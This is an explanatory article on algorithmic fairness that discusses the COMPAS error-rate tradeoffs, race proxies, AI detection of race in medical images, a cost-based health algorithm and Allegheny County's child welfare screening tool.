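Here *p* is the base rate, the share of a group that reoffends. PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of people rated high risk who reoffend. FNR, the false negative rate, is the share of reoffenders whom the tool rates low risk. FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of non-reoffenders whom the tool rates high risk. ProPublica compared false positive rates, while Northpointe compared positive predictive values.

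A hypothetical tool rates two groups of 1,000 defendants each, with a positive predictive value of 0.6 and a false negative rate of 0.4 in both. In the first group the base rate is 0.5, so 500 people reoffend and the tool flags 300 of them. Since only 60% of the people it flags reoffend, it also flags 200 of the 500 who don't, a false positive rate of 0.40. In the second group the base rate is 0.3, and the tool flags 180 of the 300 reoffenders and 120 of the other 700, a false positive rate of about 0.17. A high-risk rating is equally reliable in both groups, but a person who will not reoffend is more than twice as likely to receive one in the first group.

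In Broward County the recorded reoffending rates were 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants, so no adjustment could have satisfied both sides completely. Chouldechova estimated that keeping the rating equally reliable for both races while lowering the Black false positive rate to the white one would have meant missing about 70% of Black reoffenders. She thought it might be better, at least in some cases, to let the rating's reliability differ, for example by setting a different high-risk cutoff for each race. A white defendant rated high risk would then be less likely to reoffend than a Black defendant with the same rating, and might reasonably object.

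Someone therefore has to decide which inequality matters more, depending on what the rating is for. If it leads to jail, false positives do great harm, and a gap between the groups means that more innocent people in one group lose their liberty. If it leads to an offer of support, the same gap may favour the group with more false positives. A judge would face the same choice, because the equation applies to any sorting of people into high and low risk. Chouldechova also cites a large literature in which statistical tools tend to predict more accurately than professionals.

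The equation takes the base rates as given, but Watkins's point about arrests applies to them too. Researchers know only about reoffending that comes to official attention, and in 2015 US police solved 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes. Suppose that 60% of people in both groups reoffend, but the police catch five-sixths of the reoffenders in one group and half in the other. The recorded base rates will be 0.5 and 0.3, as in the example, and neither the scores nor the court data will show that the groups reoffended at the same rate. Nobody has shown that this happened in Broward County, and the real difference there may be large. But neither Northpointe's test nor ProPublica's can show how much of the recorded gap came from policing.

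### Whether the models are misaligned

A hiring model that Amazon developed to help choose engineers shows most clearly why Watkins objects to calling biased models misaligned. Tests showed that it favoured men, partly because of the language in their CVs, and Amazon abandoned it. Watkins told Brown that the model was "aligned quite neatly" with how the company had hired in the past.

The disagreement is partly about what a model should align with. If the standard is equal treatment, one can fairly call Amazon's model misaligned, and Watkins would agree that it fell short. His objection to the remedy is stronger, since Amazon could repair or scrap the model and still hire mostly men. Scrapping it did, however, keep the bias from growing. The *Oxford Handbook on AI Ethics Book Chapter on Race and Gender* (2019) explains that when a company uses such a tool, the company's choices become training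 data for the next version, which strengthens the bias.

Watkins applied the same reasoning to COMPAS, which he said matched how judges had historically decided who was likely to reoffend. The reasoning fits COMPAS less well, because researchers tested the tool against recorded reoffending, and a tool could predict that well while disagreeing with most judges. Past police conduct may matter more, since the police largely determine which reoffenders appear in the records. A judge who relies on the score is then also relying on old police decisions about where to patrol and whom to arrest, and may have no way to find out what those decisions were.

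## Removing race from models in health, hiring and child welfare

On Unlocking Us in 2024, Watkins said that it may be virtually impossible to withhold people's race from a model, because other data carry the same information. Withholding it seems to be the simplest way to stop the model from treating people differently by race, but he also agreed with Brown that ignoring race wrongly assumes that everyone starts from the same place. He gave two examples in that interview, a medical imaging study and a hiring platform, though he may not have used either in the TEDx talk.

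A proxy is a feature that carries information about another feature. Suppose a lender's staff used to turn down Black applicants more often than white applicants with the same finances. The lender deletes race from its records but keeps postcodes. Most applicants from one postcode are Black, so the refusal rate there is higher than the applicants' finances can explain. A model trained to copy those decisions will mark down everyone from that postcode, including its white residents. If developers delete the postcode too, the model may find the same pattern in applicants' schools or employers.

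Race-aware models also have risks. Lung tests have often compared Black patients with a lower "normal" value, so damaged lungs could appear healthy and doctors missed disease. *Promoting Equity In Clinical Decision Making* reports that a panel appointed by the American Thoracic Society rejected this use of race in 2023. Removing race was the fairer choice in this case. A more limited race-aware approach is to leave race out of the model but record it, so that developers can compare results between groups.

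### Race in medical images

Watkins did not name the imaging study, but his description fits *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* (Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues, 2022). Marzyeh Ghassemi, who also spoke at TEDxMIT, was a co-author. The team trained models to identify patients' self-reported race from images alone. They used about 680,000 chest X-rays from three American collections, as well as chest CT scans, mammograms, and X-rays of necks and hands.

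They measured accuracy by the area under the curve (AUC). If a model scores how likely each patient is to be Black, the AUC is the chance that it gives a randomly chosen Black patient a higher score than a randomly chosen patient of another race. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect model gives 1. The models scored 0.91 to 0.99 on X-rays (including those from hospitals they had not trained on), 0.87 to 0.96 on CT scans and 0.81 on mammograms. Radiologists generally cannot do this. In *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), three experienced radiologists did only slightly better than chance when judging race from chest X-rays.

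Gichoya and colleagues then tested the obvious explanations by trying to predict race from other patient data, without the image.

| Information used to predict race | AUC |
|---|---:|
| Body mass index | 0.55 |
| Diagnoses | up to 0.61 |
| Breast density and age | 0.61 |
| Age, sex, diagnoses and body build together | up to 0.65 |
| Chest X-ray with bone density information removed | 0.94–0.96 |

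None of the physical or medical data predicted race nearly as well as the images did. Models still identified race from degraded images, including X-rays filtered so heavily that the radiologists on the team could not tell they were X-rays. One ninth of an image usually worked almost as well as the whole, and even at a resolution of four pixels by four, the models did better than chance.

The source of the signal remains uncertain. In one of the team's tests, the AUC fell to 0.75 after they trained a model on data with an equal distribution of diseases, although balancing data this way often leaves fewer images to learn from. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* found that models predicted race less accurately from heart ultrasound videos and did not generalise well between institutions. They seemed to rely on other characteristics that differ between racial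 groups. *RadDiff* (2026) likewise attributes race prediction from chest X-rays largely to non-biological differences. If some of the signal comes from how hospitals take the images, standardising their methods could reduce it.

Watkins concluded from the study that models predicting loan defaults, reoffending or graduation probably also detect race without their makers noticing. This is plausible because those models use data full of proxies for race, but a study of X-rays cannot show how strong the proxies in a loan application are. The study supports the narrower claim that deleting the race column from a medical dataset does not remove the information about race.

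### Whether diagnostic models use race

Gichoya and colleagues mostly trained models to detect race, whereas a hospital would buy one trained to detect disease. *Reading Race* (Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues, 2021), an earlier version of the study, includes a test closer to the hospital's situation. The team trained a model to detect disease, froze what it had learned, and replaced only its last layer with one that predicted race. The AUC was 0.86, so the disease model had picked up racial information without being trained to.

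A model can contain information about a patient's race without using it in a diagnosis. Gichoya and colleagues wrote that AI models "appear to make use of" their ability to recognize race in producing different health outcomes. Their experiments did not test this, and they acknowledged that they had not established any new disparities.

There is some indirect evidence that models use the demographic information they contain. In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained thousands of X-ray models and found that those containing more demographic information tended to have larger gaps in error rates between groups. For race, the correlation was 0.71 in models that detect fluid around the lungs. But another factor, such as different rates of disease, could produce both the information and the gap. In *Algorithmic encoding of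 protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*, Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023) found that some of the gaps in error rates shrank when they adjusted their test data for differences in age and disease between racial groups.

Two studies from 2026 cast more doubt on the idea that models simply detect race and diagnose by it. In *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) predicted patients' race from the internal data of six models with an average AUC of 0.83. They then removed the part of that data that varied linearly with race and retrained the final step that detects disease. The average AUC for detecting disease fell by only 0.0015, and the gap between the racial groups with the best and worst results barely changed, from 0.071 to 0.070. This is good evidence against a simple racial shortcut,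 but a more flexible program could still predict race after the removal, with an AUC of 0.91, so the models may have used race in more complicated ways.

The other study, *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues, 2026), found a cause that would be easier to correct. It tested 117 chest X-ray models at each of two hospitals. None was significantly better at telling sick from healthy patients in one racial group than in another, but false positive rates differed significantly between groups for 107 models at one hospital and 54 at the other. The typical gaps were 12 and 6 false alarms per 100 X-rays without the disease, respectively.

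Both results are possible because each model applies the same cutoff to every group. Suppose the cutoff is 50. In one group, healthy patients score about 30 and sick patients about 60. In another, healthy patients score about 45 and sick patients about 75. The model separates the sick from the healthy equally well in both groups, but more healthy people in the second group score above 50 by chance, and more sick people in the first group score below it. A cutoff of 65 for the second group would remove the difference in error rates.

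Lotfinia and colleagues suggest that hospitals check the cutoff for each group before retraining a model, although they did not test correcting the cutoffs. Using different cutoffs would be a race-aware remedy, since the hospital would need patients' race both to find the gap and to apply the cutoffs. A patient could object for the same reason as a defendant judged by a different COMPAS cutoff.

### Whether corrections hold at new hospitals

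A correction that works where developers built a model may fail elsewhere. Yang, Zhang and colleagues tried several methods for reducing gaps between groups in models trained on X-rays from a Boston hospital. Some methods closed the gaps there with little loss of overall accuracy. The team then tested the models on X-rays from other sources, for 16 combinations of a diagnosis with race, sex, age, or race and sex together. In five combinations, the models that were fairer in Boston tended to be less fair elsewhere, and in three more, fairness in Boston was only weakly related to fairness elsewhere.

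This supports Watkins's doubts about technical fixes, but another of the team's results is a reason not to dismiss race-unaware models. Models that contained the least demographic information tended to have the smallest gaps at new hospitals, so removing some information about race seems to help, even if removing all of it may be impossible. The most successful method trained a model to detect disease while penalising it whenever a second program could tell a patient's group from the model's internal data. Developers therefore had to know patients' demographics to build a model that relied on them less.

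Developers can sometimes reduce the racial signal more simply. In *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness*, Sutariya and Petersen (2026) cropped X-rays to a box around the lungs. At a second hospital, this lowered the AUC for reading race from the model (0.623 to 0.593) and hardly changed the AUC for diagnosis (0.742 to 0.738). At the original hospital, cropping did not reduce the racial signal. Even without cropping, the signal was much weaker than in *Reading Race*, perhaps because Sutariya and Petersen used only front-view images, one per patient, and varied the images during training.

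Hospitals also need to know whether a model is fairer than the doctors it would assist. Yang, Liu and colleagues compared a widely studied X-ray model with three radiologists on 666 images. On the three conditions the researchers highlighted, the model was about as accurate as the radiologists or better, but its rates of missed disease differed more between Black and white patients than theirs did. A hospital that looked only at average accuracy could make care less equal by adopting the model.

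Ghassemi, who had told the TEDxMIT audience that bias in medicine was fixable, also co-wrote the Boston study. *The Limits of Fair Medical Imaging AI In The Wild* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), the study's preprint, says there is "no guarantee that deploying a fair model will lead to equitable outcomes". On this point she and Watkins agree more than their talks suggest.

### A hiring platform without race data

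Watkins's second example, which he gave in the interview, came from a conversation with the chief executive of a large AI hiring platform, which he did not name. The company had come to recognise that racial bias affected hiring through its system, but it could not tell whether Black applicants got fewer interviews than white ones because it had never asked applicants for their race when they uploaded their CVs. The chief executive, who was not one of the founders, said the question had never come up when the company built the platform.

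Without race data, the company could neither find a racial gap in its interview rates nor tell whether a correction had reduced it. If 10% of all applicants got an interview, the rate could be 10% for every group. In a pool that is three-quarters white and one-quarter Black, it could also be 12% for white applicants and 4% for Black applicants. The company's records would look the same in both cases.

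Watkins and the chief executive discussed inferring race from CVs, but the company was uncomfortable doing so. It expected to eventually have to ask, or at least invite, applicants to state their race. Guesses based on names or colleges will sometimes be wrong, and applicants who fear discrimination may decline to answer, which could make the results misleading. Still, voluntary answers kept away from employers and used only for testing would be much better than no data. The example comes from Watkins's account of one conversation, so it is weak evidence of how common the problem is, but the logic applies to any race-unaware model.

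### A health model that predicted cost

A well-known case that Watkins did not raise in the interview is a harder test of his view, because a technical change greatly reduced the bias. American health systems used a commercial algorithm to choose patients with complex needs for extra care. The algorithm did not use race and estimated need by predicting the cost of each patient's care. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) found in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* that Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score.

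The cause was unequal access to care. Suppose two patients have the same four chronic illnesses, but one sees a doctor regularly and costs $10,000 a year, while the other struggles to get appointments and costs $7,000. A model that predicts both costs perfectly will still rank the second patient as less in need. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* notes that the cost predictions were equally accurate for Black and white patients, so checking accuracy alone would not have revealed the problem.

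Obermeyer and colleagues estimated that the bias cut the number of Black patients selected for extra care by more than half. If equally sick patients had been treated equally, Black patients' share of those receiving help would have risen from 17.7% to 46.5%. Changing what the algorithm predicted achieved only part of that increase. When the researchers trained comparable models on different targets, Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the model predicted cost and 26.7% when it predicted chronic illness. They also worked with the algorithm's maker on a version that combined predictions of health and cost. At the same risk scores, this version reduced Black patients' excess of chronic illnesses over white patients by 84%, from 48,772 conditions to 7,758.

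On a technical reading, the developers had simply chosen the wrong target. They could correct it without first reforming hospitals or housing, and the new target would direct more help to sick Black patients straight away. Software may help to find such errors. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* describes a tool that compared total costs, avoidable costs and active chronic conditions as targets. Using a racially balanced sample of 1,024 patients, about 3% of the available data, the tool could identify which target produced the least bias.

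The other reading is closer to Watkins's. Cost looks like a neutral measure of need to anyone who doesn't know that equally sick people receive unequal care. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* suggests that the data scientists may not have realised how much structural inequities would affect a measure based on cost. Using the software tool still requires this knowledge, because somebody has to suggest chronic illness as an alternative and collect the data.

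The two readings are compatible. Knowledge of unequal access explained the error, which supports Watkins's call for experts from outside computer science. But an ordinary change to the model greatly reduced the error, and that is evidence against his prediction that technical fairness work will be largely ineffective. The evidence comes from one algorithm at one academic medical centre, and the change did not make access more equal. Patients who rarely see a doctor may also have undiagnosed illnesses, so even a count of chronic conditions can understate their needs.

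### Child welfare screening in Allegheny County

Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, is the subject of a dispute over whether people make a model's results fairer. When someone reports suspected child neglect or abuse, a county worker decides whether to "screen in" the call for investigation. Since 2016 the Allegheny Family Screening Tool has given workers a score from 1 to 20 for the risk that the child will be removed from home within two years. The tool uses county records and leaves out race, but the records can still contain proxies for race, because a family that relies on public benefits or public mental health services has more county records than one that pays privately.

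Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022), in *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, analysed four years of screening decisions and interviewed workers. The disparity in screen-in rates between Black and white children was 9% in the workers' decisions, but would have been 20% if the county had followed the algorithm alone. The workers said they considered the whole situation and made allowances for what the score left out. This is the reverse of automation bias, and it supports Watkins's view that people should remain responsible for the decision.

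The county called the result hypothetical, since it had never let the tool decide alone and workers could override the score. This is a fair objection to using the result as a measure of the tool's actual effect. The workers had also seen the scores, so the 9% figure cannot show how they would have decided without them. Comparing decisions before and after the county introduced the tool is more relevant to whether it should use it. Stanford researchers made this comparison in an evaluation that the county commissioned, published in 2019. They reported a moderate improvement in identifying children who needed further help and a smaller racial disparity in the rates at which the county opened cases.

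Both studies can be right, because the tool may have improved on the county's earlier practice while still producing a larger racial disparity than the workers who used it. A smaller disparity or a better match with later removals doesn't prove that workers investigated the right families, since removals, like arrests, partly reflect the authorities' own decisions.

Oregon stopped using a similar tool in 2022. Allegheny County was still using its own in January 2023, when the Associated Press reported that the US Justice Department was examining whether it discriminated against families with disabilities. That concern also involves proxies, since records of mental health treatment can reveal a parent's disability even if disability is not an input to the tool.
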